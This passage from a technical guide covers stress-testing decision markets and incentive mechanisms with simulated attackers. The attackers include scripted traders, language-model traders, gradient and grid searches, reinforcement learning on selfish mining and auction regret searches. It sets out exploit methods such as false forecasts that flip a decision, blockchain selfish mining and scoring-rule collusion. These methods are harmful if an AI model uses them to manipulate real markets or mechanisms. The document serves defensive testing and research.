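Much of the market's resilience comes from its assumptions. Each round, every ordinary trader receives a new, independent signal that by default centres on the truth, so traders can't stay wrong for long unless they ignore their signals. In runs without a whale, the price tracked the truth until average stubbornness exceeded about 0.8, but giving all the traders the same bias made the price inaccurate. Among well-informed and independent traders, a whale's influence in the model grows with its money and the size of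 its error. The model does not establish whether a particular company's staff are well informed and independent.

The whale isn't a strategic attacker either, because it has no stake in the election, doesn't time its trades and ignores its own effect on the price. The runs therefore give no estimate of deviation gain or cost of attack, and there is no decision loss because nobody acts on the price. Well-informed traders earned more when a whale was present. In a real market, this might attract others to bet against the whale, but the model has a fixed number of traders.

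To check the model against reality, Smart and colleagues compared its typical price errors of 7 to 30 cents with gaps of 5 to 30 percentage points between real market prices and *The Economist*'s 2016 and 2020 election forecasts. (They call the market PredictIt in one place and Polymarket in another.) The similarity is weak support for the model, because *The Economist*'s forecasts are only estimates of the true probabilities, and even a badly wrong simulation could produce errors in so wide a range.

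### Scripted attackers

*A simulation framework for measuring robustness of incentive mechanisms* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) presents an early general method for testing a mechanism against attackers who follow a script. The method measures what share of participants can be attackers before the others stop behaving honestly.

The method starts with N honest participants and adds M attackers who all use the same scripted strategy. The mechanism runs repeatedly, and the participants who began honest gradually switch to strategies with higher payoffs. At each step, the program picks one of these N participants at random and assigns them a strategy, with probability proportional to the strategy's number of users times their average payoff. It occasionally brings back a strategy that has died out. The tester repeats the process 50 times, and if honesty survives every time, she adds another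 attacker. Robustness is M/(M + N) for the largest M at which honesty survives all 50 runs.

Liu and colleagues first tried this on games with known answers. In one, two players each earn 1 if both choose left, 0.5 if both choose right, and nothing if they differ. In theory, choosing left is the better strategy until two-thirds of the population always chooses right, and with large populations the simulated threshold was close to this.

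They then tested four mechanisms for getting honest ratings of online sellers. One pays buyers according to how their ratings compare with other buyers', and another does the same at the lowest possible cost. A "credibility" mechanism suspends both buyer and seller when their accounts of a sale disagree. A "trust-based" mechanism gets sellers to offer better deals to buyers whom many others have chosen as advisers.

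| Attack | Most robust | Least robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | All four withstood it fully | |
| Always the opposite of the true rating | Trust-based | Low-cost payments |
| False ratings, then a new identity | Both payment mechanisms | Credibility |
| A group that jointly rates good sellers down | Credibility | Trust-based |

A tester who tried only the second attack would have chosen the trust-based mechanism, which did worst against the fourth attack. Honest buyers rarely choose a lone liar as an adviser, but colluding liars can choose one another and build good reputations. The credibility mechanism limits the damage by suspending colluders for several periods, but a suspended buyer can return under a new name.

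Liu and colleagues tested one kind of attack at a time, and the buyers who began honest could choose only between honesty and that attack. Their measure also records whether honesty persists, not whether the decision is right. In the two-option example, one informed trader made the decision-maker choose B while everyone else could keep reporting honestly. A mechanism could score well on robustness and still have a serious decision loss, so tests of decision markets need to measure both.

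Scripts test only attacks that somebody has already thought of. For the supplier market, these would include the false reports near 0.45, news withheld until the close, and trades split among ten accounts. Each script should run with the attacker moving early, in the middle and last.

In sensitivity runs, the tester repeats all this with different settings. Smart and colleagues varied one trader attribute at a time, with 30 simulations for each value, which can miss the effects of changing attributes together. In the supplier specification, a sweep over b with one of B's agents present would suggest that the cheap lie stops being profitable when b reaches about $1,510. With two agents that figure doubles, so the tester has to vary b and the number of agents together.

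### Language models as traders

A language model can read the rules and choose its own trades, so unlike a scripted trader, it may react to a new rule in ways that the tester didn't program. Maresca used ten traders running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to test paying interest on open positions, a policy that the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket had recently adopted. Money tied up in a bet for two years could earn a return elsewhere, so traders may avoid questions that take a long time to settle. Markets used to guide decisions often have this problem, because the effects of a decision can take years to appear.

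Each trader had $10,000 and ten rounds in which to post offers to buy and sell. Half the traders were told in their prompts that they had a high tolerance for risk, and the other half that they had a medium one. The event had a true probability of 0.05 or 0.95 and would settle in four days or two years. Over two years, traders could earn a safe 8% on leftover cash or an expected 20% in a riskier asset. Over four days, both returns were close to zero. In half the sessions, positions also earned interest at the safe rate. There were 100 sessions for each combination, or 400 in all.

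| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 4 days, interest | 2 years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average final price error (percentage points) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Share of wealth in the market at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |

Without interest, the longer wait increased the price error by 0.72 percentage points, and interest removed about 83% of that increase. But when Maresca measured the price by the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, instead of by the last trade, the increase shrank to 0.40 points and was no longer statistically significant. The effect on participation is far too large to depend on such details. This effect may also matter more for security, because Rasooly and Rozzi found in a field experiment that manipulation lasted longest in thin markets.

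Maresca removed traders with a low tolerance for risk after pilot runs showed that they rarely traded. The participation figures therefore come from a population unusually willing to trade. A tester who wants to know how thin a market might become should keep the risk-averse traders in.

The market also pooled information badly. A trader who relied only on her own 200 draws would be wrong by about 1.3 points on average, and someone who saw all 2,000 draws would be wrong by about 0.4. The market was wrong by 2.0 points even in the best conditions, and its error grew as trading went on in all four treatments. A baseline this weak can make a further distortion hard to interpret.

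Earlier research on real markets found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points for questions more than 100 days from settlement. Maresca suggests that the real figures may be high because distant events are also harder to predict, whereas the simulated traders had equally good information at both horizons. GPT-5.2 may also respond to a two-year wait differently from people. The wait existed only as text in the prompt and as higher returns on the alternatives.

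### Where they differ from people

One way to find out whether language models behave like people is to give them an experiment that people have already done. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, did this with 15 language models and an experiment that Cars Hommes and colleagues published in 2008. Six participants forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods, and the closer a forecast is to the actual price, the more it earns. The forecasts also set the price:

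price now = (average forecast for the next period + 3)/1.05

The 3 is the asset's dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the asset's fundamental value, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so an inflated forecast nearly comes true. An asset futarchy, where token prices determine decisions, could have a similar feedback loop.

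Five of the six human groups produced bubbles, which Saxena and colleagues define as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. In markets where all six traders ran on the same language model, five of the 15 models produced bubbles. With three others, GPT-5 Mini and two of Google's Gemini models, the price stayed at or very near 60. The remaining seven produced no bubbles, but their forecasts were usually biased.

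Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, came closest to the human results.

| | People | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Markets with a bubble | 83% | 100% |
| Average overpricing, as a multiple of fundamental value | 2.40 | 3.25 |
| Periods from the start of the bubble to its peak | 15.6 | 6.6 |
| Periods from the peak to half the peak price | 3.2 | 8.6 |

The models' bubbles grew more than twice as fast as the human ones and took more than twice as long to deflate. A tester who compared only the frequency and size of bubbles might accept Qwen3-14B as a stand-in for people, and would then misjudge, for example, how long a decision-maker should wait for a suspicious price to correct itself. Qwen3-14B also stopped producing bubbles when the experimenters switched off its step-by-step reasoning.

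A model's behaviour in a market of its own copies poorly predicted its behaviour with other models. Saxena and colleagues built a market from six different language models, only two of which produced bubbles when trading only with their own copies, and ran it 50 times. About half the runs had a bubble, some after a long stable period. Gemini-3-Flash always forecast 60 among its own copies. When it traded with five copies of Qwen3-14B, it stopped forecasting 60, began predicting what the others would forecast, and earned 535.5 per period against their 387.9. The bubbles also became shorter and sharper. GPT-5 Mini switched to following the trend when it traded with the Qwen3-14B copies, but it did so more cautiously, earned only 320.1 and made the bubbles slower to form.

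A language model may have read about the experiment during training. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes used the price equation in its explanations even though the instructions didn't contain it. When Saxena and colleagues asked the models directly, several of the stronger ones recognised the experiment or its main finding, though none gave the right height for the bubbles. Qwen3-14B showed no sign of recognising it. OpenAI's o3 produced bubbles and recognised the experiment, so any resemblance to human behaviour could partly come from memory.

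### Ten copies of one model

Running more copies of one language model is cheap, but it adds little information if they all make the same mistakes. If N forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about as much as

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With ρ = 0, ten forecasters count as ten, and with ρ = 1, they count as one. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured a correlation of 0.70 between traders running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Ten of them were therefore worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4 independent forecasters. However many copies join, the number can never exceed 1/0.70, which is also about 1.4.

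The traders used a logarithmic market scoring rule to bet on which of two answers to a question was right. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 traders each picked the right answer between 66% and 70% of the time, so adding copies of the trader made no visible difference. Begin and colleagues also report that a ten-trader market scored 67.6% and a single trader alone scored 70.2%, but the difference is within the margin of error.

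Mixing model families helps more than adding copies. The average correlation between traders from different families was 0.40, which gives about 2.2 independent forecasters out of ten if no two traders share a model. If five run on Llama and five on Qwen2.5, 20 of the 45 pairs share a model, and the measured correlations give about 1.9. Assigning copies of Llama ten different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, gave 2.05, up from 1.57 in a comparison run without roles. Making some copies answer more randomly than others had a similar effect but seemed to reduce accuracy somewhat.

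Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimization, a stage of training that teaches a model to favour the answers people prefer. In one family of models, the correlation rose during this stage from 0.56 to 0.80 in the version with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the version with 70 billion.

These numbers may not carry over to other settings. The market runs used small models (7 to 9 billion parameters), and every question had two possible answers. The questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, where models trained on similar text are especially likely to make the same mistake. The formula measures whether traders are wrong together, which is only a rough guide to how much information a price contains. Testers should measure the correlation again with their own models and questions.

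The measurement matters for any test that relies on competition, because 40 copies of one model standing in for Hanson's many competing traders may give the attacker little more competition than one or two traders would. Mistakes shared by all the copies could also give the attacker openings that a more varied crowd would close.

### Checking a simulation against human data

Before relying on simulated traders to predict how people will use a mechanism, a tester should work through these checks:

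- Decide whom the simulated traders represent. If AI agents will trade in the live market, human data are the wrong standard, and the tester should use the same models and settings as those agents.
- Find a human experiment with similar payments, information and group size, and keep its instructions as close to the original as possible.
- Choose the measures, and how close the match must be, before running anything. Include timing as well as averages, since timing is where Qwen3-14B failed.
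- Compare individuals as well as prices. People who disagree and copies that make the same mistake can produce the same average forecast.
- Compare the spread of results across runs with the spread across human groups. There may be few groups to compare with: the Hommes experiment had six.
- Ask each language model to name the experiment and its result, and search its explanations for facts that the instructions left out. Then change the numbers and run it again. A dividend of 4.2 instead of 3, for example, would move the fundamental value from 60 to 84.
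- Change the wording, the amount of randomness, the length of memory and the reasoning setting, and see which results survive.
- Keep participants who refuse to trade, and report how many there are.
- Test the simulation on a change of rules for which human data exist from both before and after. A simulation that reproduces behaviour under the old rule may still be wrong about the new one.

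## Searching for a single participant's profitable deviation

To look beyond scripted attacks, the tester can fix how everyone else behaves and have a program choose the remaining participant's moves so as to maximise her payoff. The strategy that earns her the most, given what the others do, is her best response, and its advantage over honesty is her deviation gain. (Groups that deviate together need a separate test.)

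The best gain the program finds is only a lower bound on the true best gain. The supplier specification allows gains of up to $50, so finding a strategy worth $135 proves that the mechanism fails. If the best strategy found is worth $5, the mechanism may be safe, or the program may have missed the strategy worth $135.

Even the lower bound holds only if the tester measures the best-scoring strategy again on fresh runs. Suppose 81 strategies all gain nothing, and the tester estimates each one's gain from 100 independent runs. With the payment noise in the supplier market, each estimate has a standard error of about $250, and the highest of the 81 estimates will typically be about $600.

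### A valley between honesty and the exploit

The two-option example shows how easily a search can miss an exploit. The current forecasts are 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B, the last participant knows that B's true chance is 0.2, and the decision-maker always takes the leader. Start from the honest report, keep B at 0.2 and lower the report on A:

| Report on A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Just above 0.2 | Just below 0.2 |
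|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payment | 0 | −0.02 | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.58 | +0.335 |

While A leads, lying about it costs money. Once A falls below B, the exploit pays its 0.335.

A gradient search measures how the payoff responds to small changes in the reports, then adjusts the reports to raise the payoff. If it starts at the honest report, it stays there, because a small change to A lowers the payment and a small change to B has no effect. If it starts with B above A and A above 0.2, it lowers B towards its true value until B drops below A, and then moves A back to 0.7. With small steps, the search reaches the exploit only if it starts with A below 0.2 and B above A, which is the case for 18% of all possible pairs of reports.

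Sixteen random starts therefore give a better than 95% chance of finding the exploit. If B has four rivals like A instead of one, all four of their reports must start below 0.2. Only about 0.13% of starting points then work, so the tester needs about 2,200 starts for the same chance.

A coarse grid does much better here. Trying 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for each report takes 25 evaluations and finds a gain of 0.309, with reports of 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B. The grid has to vary both reports together, because changing only one and leaving the other at the market's current forecast never yields a profit.

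A coarse grid can understate the gain from a deviation, as it does in the supplier specification. There, one of B's agents can gain $135 by reporting both suppliers near 0.45, with B slightly ahead. If ties go to A, a grid with steps of 0.1 (81 combinations) finds a gain of only $23, with A at 0.4 and B at 0.5. This is within the $50 tolerance, so the tester would pass an unsafe mechanism. Steps of 0.01 reveal a gain of about $125 but take 9,801 evaluations. Starting a gradient search from the best point on the coarse grid takes fewer evaluations. The search raises A and lowers B until they almost meet near 0.45, recovering nearly all of the $135.

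### Learners that stay honest when lying pays

In their 2022 simulations, Wang and Pfeiffer used learning agents to search for a profitable deviation, and most of the agents missed it. A decision-maker chooses between two urns and wants one of the "red" type, in which two-thirds of the balls are red, rather than the other type, in which one-third are. In each round, every agent draws a ball from one of the urns, sees the previous forecasts and reports a new probability for each urn. Payments follow the logarithmic market scoring rule. An honest agent who draws a red ball should double the odds that the urn it drew from is the red type, which raises a forecast of 0.5 to 0.667.

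The agents start with random weights on the colour of the ball and on the previous forecasts. They learn by policy gradient, adding noise to their reports and shifting the weights towards whatever scored better. The final reports became almost exactly right under a randomized rule that chose the leading urn 90% of the time, with 3, 5, 9 or 15 agents each holding one ball. These reports were about as accurate as those of a single learner who saw every ball.

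Wang and Pfeiffer then had the decision-maker always take the leading urn, and trained one agent alone. As in the two-option example, the agent now gains more by lying than by reporting honestly, because it needs the decision-maker to take the urn that its information is about. In most runs the agent still learned to report honestly. In others it learned to under-report the rival urn, but only after drawing a red ball. The agent can also gain by lying after drawing a blue ball, but the lie has to be much bigger.

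For example, suppose the forecasts are 0.4 for urn 1 and 0.6 for urn 2, and the agent draws from urn 1. A red ball raises its estimate for urn 1 to 0.571. It then needs to lower the forecast for urn 2 only slightly below that, and its expected payment falls by about 0.002 before jumping to 0.060. A blue ball lowers the estimate to 0.25, so the agent has to lower the forecast for urn 2 from 0.6 to below 0.25. Its expected payment then falls by 0.27 before jumping to 0.050. Noise in the reports can get a learner past the first dip but probably not the second.

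When three agents reported in turn, a different strategy appeared. The first agent over-reported both urns, even after drawing a blue ball, and took most of the reward. The later agents corrected it, and the final forecasts were as accurate as under the randomized rule. Over-reporting raises the first agent's expected reward because the rule scores only the urn the decision-maker chooses, and she chooses the one that still looks good after everyone has reported. If each urn has an even chance of being red but the chosen urn is red 60% of the time, an opening report of 0.6 on both earns an expected 0.02. The same selection effect raised the price of the refundable coin in the first section. Here the deviation gain comes with almost no decision loss, so a tester who checked only the final forecasts would have missed the deviation.

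The agents could also use only some strategies. Each report was a weighted sum of what the agent saw, so no agent could learn to lie only in rounds where the lie would change the decision. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest using global optimisers in future, which would take much more computation.

In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) propose that a decision-maker with some private information should pay agents to forecast that information instead of the outcome. The agents' pay then doesn't depend on the action taken, and she can always choose the best one. In simulations with learners similar to those in their previous experiment, decisions were about as good as if one reasoner had held all the information. The theoretical argument gives a good reason to expect honesty, but the simulations again add little to it, because learners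 of this kind usually stayed honest even when lying would have earned them more.

### Learning to attack a blockchain

An attacker who moves many times needs a plan instead of a single best report. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that maximise its long-run reward. *SquirRL* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) applied it to blockchains, shared ledgers that participants called miners extend one block at a time. In Bitcoin, a miner earns a reward for each of her blocks that ends up in the longest chain. In an attack called selfish mining, she keeps new blocks secret until publishing them will displace other miners' blocks.

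To use the method, the designer writes a simulator of the protocol and chooses what the attacker can see, what she can do, and what she is rewarded for. For Bitcoin, the attacker sees the lengths of her private chain and the public chain, and whether she can currently force a tie. She can abandon her private chain, publish enough of it to overtake the public one, publish enough to tie, or keep mining in secret. Her reward is her share of all block rewards.

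Hou and colleagues first tested their program on attacks with known solutions. Earlier work had calculated the optimal selfish-mining strategy against honest miners and found that, if half of them side with the attacker in a tie, selfish mining is profitable only for a miner with more than 25% of the computing power. The program learned to mine honestly below 25% and came within 1% of the optimal reward above it. In block withholding, a mining pool sends members into a rival pool, where they share its income but hold back the blocks they find. The program also learned the known equilibrium for this attack, with strategies and rewards within 0.01 of the theoretical values.

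The main new attack was on Casper FFG, a voting system then planned for the Ethereum blockchain. Participants put down deposits and vote on which blocks, called checkpoints, should become permanent. They are supposed to support the checkpoint on the longer chain, and those who back a losing checkpoint lose part of their deposit. The attacker secretly mines two checkpoints in a row. When honest miners publish a rival checkpoint, she publishes her first one and waits until the rival has nearly a third of the votes. She then publishes the second, which makes her chain the longer one. The remaining voters support it, and the honest voters who backed the rival lose part of their deposits.

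Combining voting with selfish mining raised the attacker's share of voting rewards by up to 30% in a simplified version of the protocol. An earlier analysis had shown honest voting to be an equilibrium, but it considered voting alone. Tests of a decision market could miss a profitable deviation in the same way if they leave out the other markets in which its participants trade.

Hou and colleagues also fixed one miner on the selfish-mining strategy that is optimal against honest miners and trained another to respond. The learner earned more than it would have by copying that strategy, so the strategy isn't stable once others use it too. With three learning attackers, they found no profit from selfish mining, though they caution that this is not a proof.

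The multi-attacker experiments exposed a flaw in a standard attacker model. Security researchers often assume a "rushing" attacker, who sees what honest parties do before acting, because the extra information seems to make the test harsher. With two attackers, this assumption sometimes left the learner worse off than an honest miner, even if the learner followed the honest strategy exactly.

Letting attackers see more can give one of them the means to hurt another. In a small voting game, A votes 0 or 1 at random, attackers B and C also vote, and C earns the number of votes for the winning option. If B can see A's vote, B can always vote the other way, and C always earns 2. If A's vote is hidden and B votes at random, all three agree a quarter of the time, and C earns 2.25 on average.

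Hou and colleagues repaired the model by treating the honest miner as a player with a fixed strategy and leaving several turns between new blocks, so that attackers could react but could also behave exactly like honest miners. An easy way to look for such flaws in any simulation is to have the attacker follow the honest strategy and check that she earns the honest payoff.

The repair made learning harder because the program had to plan further ahead, and the default training settings gave poor results. Hou and colleagues trained for about two million episodes, started some of them in the middle of a known attack, and temporarily gave the learner a small bonus for withholding blocks. They recommend biasing the search towards dishonesty in general. The tester should remove any such bonus before measuring the gain, because the real mechanism doesn't include it.

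### False bids in learned auctions

Auction designers have used payoff searches on a larger scale. In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network called RegretNet to decide who gets each item and what everyone pays. The network's structure doesn't guarantee that honest bidding is best, so they measured each bidder's deviation gain, which they call regret. It is the most she could gain from a false bid with the others' bids held fixed.

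During training, a search takes 25 gradient steps to improve each bidder's false bid, and the network then adjusts the auction to make the false bids less profitable. During testing, the search tries 1,000 random starting bids for each of 10,000 sets of bidders and takes 2,000 steps from each starting bid. Gradients are useful here because the network's outputs change smoothly with the bids, whereas the output of a decision rule that always picks the leader jumps when the leader changes.

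Later designers tested their own auctions with weaker searches. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) retested several of these auctions. The results below are for three bidders and ten items, with each item worth between 0 and 1 to each bidder.

| Auction | Starts and steps in the original test | Regret in the original test | Regret found by You and colleagues |
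|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1,000 starts, 2,000 steps | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| ALGnet | 300 starts, 300 steps | 0.0016 | 0.0047 |
| RegretFormer | 1 start, 1,000 steps | 0.0052 | 0.3658 |

RegretFormer's regret was about 70 times the original figure. RegretFormer had also appeared to bring in more revenue than RegretNet (6.18 against 5.54), but that comparison assumes that bidders bid honestly.

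More computing alone would not have exposed the problem. You et al. ran RegretNet's large search on RegretFormer and found a regret of only 0.011. They found 0.144 with ALGnet's search, which used far fewer starts and steps but moved the bids only a hundredth as far at each step. RegretNet's longer steps probably skipped over the profitable bids.

RegretFormer had passed a check for underestimated regret. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022), which introduced RegretFormer, tested it with false bids that searches had found against two other auction networks. These did no better than the bids from RegretFormer's own search, and the paper concluded that there was no evidence of underestimated regret. But a false bid that works well against one auction may work poorly against another, so the searches could agree even if they all missed the best attack.

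For ALGnet, You and colleagues proved that the original search had underestimated the gain from false bids. They changed a bidder's bid on one item at a time, trying 1,000 values for each, and found a gain of 0.0022. The best false bid over all ten items must gain at least that much, but the original search had reported 0.0016.

Searching all combinations of 1,000 values for ten items would take 10³⁰ evaluations per bidder, while searching the items separately takes 10,000. You et al. therefore search each item separately, combine the best bids, and use the results as starting points for a gradient search. With five bidders and ten items, this took 1.2 hours on ALGnet and matched a random-start search that took 217 hours. On RegretFormer, the search also needed 240 randomised starting bids. Nobody knows the true regret for the larger auctions, so even the new figures are lower bounds.

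### Choosing a search method

An evolutionary search keeps a population of strategies, copies the most profitable ones and makes random changes to the copies. It needs no gradient and can cross a valley of less profitable strategies in one jump if the changes are large enough. In the two-option example, suppose the whole population is honest and the random changes to each copy's two reports have a standard deviation of about 0.1. Only about one copy in 5,000 will put B ahead of A. Copies that get halfway there earn less than honest ones, so the search tends to drop them.

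Noise increases the number of runs every method needs. At the previous section's figure of about 9,400 runs per strategy, a grid of 81 strategies needs about 760,000 runs and one of 9,801 needs 92 million. A bandit method saves runs by trying each strategy briefly and then concentrating on the promising ones. *General Robustness Evaluation of Incentive Mechanism against Bounded Rationality Using Continuum-Armed Bandits* (Hu, Zhang and Li, 2019) develops a version for strategies that vary over a continuous range, with a proven limit on its error rate. The paper's measure of robustness covers the mechanism's performance as well as the participants' incentives. Guarantees for such methods usually require that similar strategies earn similar payoffs, which isn't true where a tiny change in a forecast switches the decision.

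| Search | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 81 evaluations for two forecasts in steps of 0.1; 531,441 for three trades of two forecasts each | Misses exploits narrower than its steps |
| Gradient | Low per start, but may need thousands of starts | Stops at honesty or another local peak; wrong step size |
| Evolutionary | Often many thousands of evaluations | Loses the intermediate strategies; the population becomes too similar |
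| Reinforcement learning | About 100,000 steps for simple selfish mining, far more with several attackers | Poor planning when rewards come late; sensitive to training settings |
| Bandit | Fewer noisy runs than a full grid | Abandons a region before sampling a narrow exploit in it |

For a market with a few forecasts and one trade per person, a coarse grid search followed by gradient refinement is a sensible default. Reinforcement learning is worthwhile when the attacker trades repeatedly or has to decide when to trade. The choice of algorithm also matters. In simple selfish mining, Hou and colleagues found that one standard method needed about ten times as many steps as another, but the slower one was more stable with several learning attackers.

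Whatever the search method, the tester should run it from many starting points and plot the best gain found against search effort. On ALGnet with 300 starts, the measured regret was 0.00014 after 100 steps, 0.00156 after 300, 0.00463 after 1,000 and 0.00467 after 2,000. A tester who stopped after 300 steps would have reported about a third of the final figure. The curve should flatten before the tester stops, but a flat curve doesn't prove that the search found the largest gain, because it can also level off at a lower peak.

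### Planting exploits to test the searcher

A direct way to judge a search is to plant exploits in copies of the mechanism and see whether it finds them. The share it finds is its known-exploit recall. For the supplier market, with b at $1,000, the plants could include:

- **A deterministic rule in place of the randomized one.** The last trader can gain $335, but only by crossing the valley.
- **A $500 payment to one trader if B wins.** The gain is $135, and a coarse grid will understate it.
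- **A chance for a colleague to reply to every trade except the last.** The first exploit now works only at the close and loses money earlier, so the search has to discover the timing.
- **A rounding error of one cent per trade in the trader's favour.** Each trade earns almost nothing, but 10,000 of them earn $100.

The person running the search shouldn't know what the planted exploits are, or she may tune the search to find them. The tester should also include a copy with no exploit, such as the randomized rule with a trader who has no stake in the decision. Any gain the search finds there is due to noise or a bug.

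If the search misses a planted exploit, the tester should improve it and try again with new exploits, because a search tuned on the old exploits will look better than it is. Even a search that finds 20 out of 20 could have a true recall as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. That figure applies only to exploits like the planted ones. A search over forecasts and trading times will never find a bribe, however many starting points it tries, because bribery isn't in its action space.

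## Testing what happens when all participants adapt

A mechanism can fail even if a search finds that one participant's best response is to report honestly, because participants may agree to deviate together or keep adjusting to one another until none of them is honest. Wang and Pfeiffer's agents learned to over-report both urns when three of them trained together, but not when one trained alone.

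### A certain profit from colluding

Suppose two forecasters put the chance of an event at 0.3 and 0.7. Each forecaster's penalty is the square of the difference between her report and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

| Reports | Total penalty if the event happens | Total penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Honest (0.3 and 0.7) | 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 | 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58 |
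| Both 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

If the two forecasters both report 0.5 instead of what they believe, their combined penalty falls by 0.08 whatever happens. The score is still proper for each of them alone, since each expects her own penalty to rise by 0.04 when she lies. But each also expects the other's penalty to fall by 0.12. They can share the gain by agreeing that whoever's penalty falls will pay the other 0.20, which leaves both 0.04 better off for certain. A search that varies one report at a time can't find this scheme, because honesty is each forecaster's best report whatever the other reports.

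Simon French described this kind of collusion in the 1980s for the quadratic score and others of similar shape. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, proved that it works against every scoring rule for a yes-or-no event under which only an honest report maximizes a forecaster's expected score. They call it arbitrage, and any group whose members disagree can do it. Under squared penalties, the group gains the sum of the squared distances between its members' beliefs and their average, so tripling those distances multiplies the gain by nine. The forecasters don't have to know about it. A website that collects forecasts could pay its users as if it had passed on their reports, submit the average instead and keep the difference.

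The harm depends on what the decision-maker does with the reports. If she takes a simple average, she gets 0.5 whether or not the reports are honest, and the decision loss is zero. If she trusts the first forecaster twice as much as the second, honest reports would have given her 0.43 instead of 0.5. She also can't see that the forecasters disagreed, or learn which of them is more accurate.

Chun and Shachter extend the result to market scoring rules, provided that an outsider trades before each colluder and doesn't react to the colluders' reports. With a logarithmic rule and b = $1,000, forecasters who believe 0.3 and 0.7 would then gain $174 for certain, over three times the $50 tolerance in the supplier specification. If the two trade back to back, the intermediate scores cancel and the certain profit disappears. Real traders do react to prices, so a tester should let the simulated outsiders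 react and measure how much of the $174 remains.

### Payment rules that resist collusion

Chun and Shachter doubted that any strictly proper mechanism could prevent arbitrage. In *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) found one that works if nobody reports a probability too close to 0 or 1. However, they put its largest payment at around 10¹³ for five forecasters reporting between 0.1 and 0.9. Scaling the payments down would leave forecasters with almost no reward for accuracy when their average forecast is near 0.5.

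*Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives a full solution. With two forecasters, the operator can pay each one her own score minus the other's, so the payments always sum to zero. With m forecasters, Neyman and Roughgarden subtract (m − 1)² times the score of the others' average forecast from each forecaster's score, then add a term that depends on the probability the others gave to the actual outcome. No group of forecasters can then guarantee itself a profit.

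Neyman and Roughgarden themselves show that a group can still raise its expected total. Suppose three forecasters all think an event has a 50% chance of happening. If all three claim to be certain that it will happen, each expects to earn 1.5 more than by reporting honestly, on a scale where a single quadratic score runs from −1 to 1. Under ordinary quadratic scoring, they would have nothing to gain from colluding because they agree. The repair therefore prevents a riskless collusion that preserves the average forecast, but makes a risky one that ruins the forecast profitable in expectation. A test that included only the averaging scheme would miss this flaw.

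Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, claims to close this gap by pairing forecasters at random and paying each her own score minus her partner's. The proof covers only each forecaster's own expected earnings, so it leaves out side payments. Suppose the colluders who believe 0.3 and 0.7 are in a group with two outsiders. One time in three, the colluders face each other and their total is zero. Otherwise both face outsiders, and averaging their reports gains them the usual 0.08. They gain about 0.053 on average and never lose.

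The tester can look for collusion by treating a group as one participant who submits several reports and keeps the total payment. The search methods from the previous section then apply. For two forecasters, even a coarse grid search finds the averaging scheme. Ten participants can form 1,013 groups of two or more, including 45 pairs. When participants are interchangeable, the tester can run far fewer tests by checking one group of each size.

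### Building a payoff table by simulation

Even without an agreement, the best strategy can change as others adapt. Empirical game-theoretic analysis tracks those changes by using simulation to work out which combinations of strategies would last. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey two decades of it. In a forecast-based mechanism, the tester would proceed as follows:

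1. Choose a few strategies, such as honest reporting, the scripted attacks and the best exploit from a single-participant search.
2. Simulate every combination of these strategies many times.
3. Enter each participant's average payoff in a table, and record the decision loss beside it.
4. Find the equilibria, the combinations in which nobody gains by switching alone.
5. Hold the others at an equilibrium and search the whole action space for something better.
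6. Add any better strategy to the table and repeat, until the search finds no gain above the tolerance.

Wellman and colleagues illustrate the table with three bidders in a series of three auctions. The highest bidder wins and pays her bid. Under each strategy, a bidder offers a fixed percentage of the value that the next item would add to the items she has already won. The averages come from 10,000 runs of each combination of strategies.

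| The other two bid | Payoff from bidding 30% | From bidding 50% | From bidding 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 30% | **51.5** | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| 30%, 50% | **44.7** | 40.9 | 27.0 |
| 30%, 70% | **39.8** | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| 50%, 50% | **36.9** | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 50%, 70% | 32.0 | **33.3** | 23.9 |
| 70%, 70% | 28.0 | **29.9** | 22.0 |

A tester who assumed the others would bid 70% would conclude 50% is the best reply. But once everybody bids 50%, a bidder does slightly better by bidding 30%, and the only equilibrium is for all three to bid 30%. Wellman and colleagues also simulated a bid of 40%. Against two bidders at 30% it earned about 50.5, which isn't enough to make switching from 30% worthwhile. A bid below 30% is the obvious next one to test.

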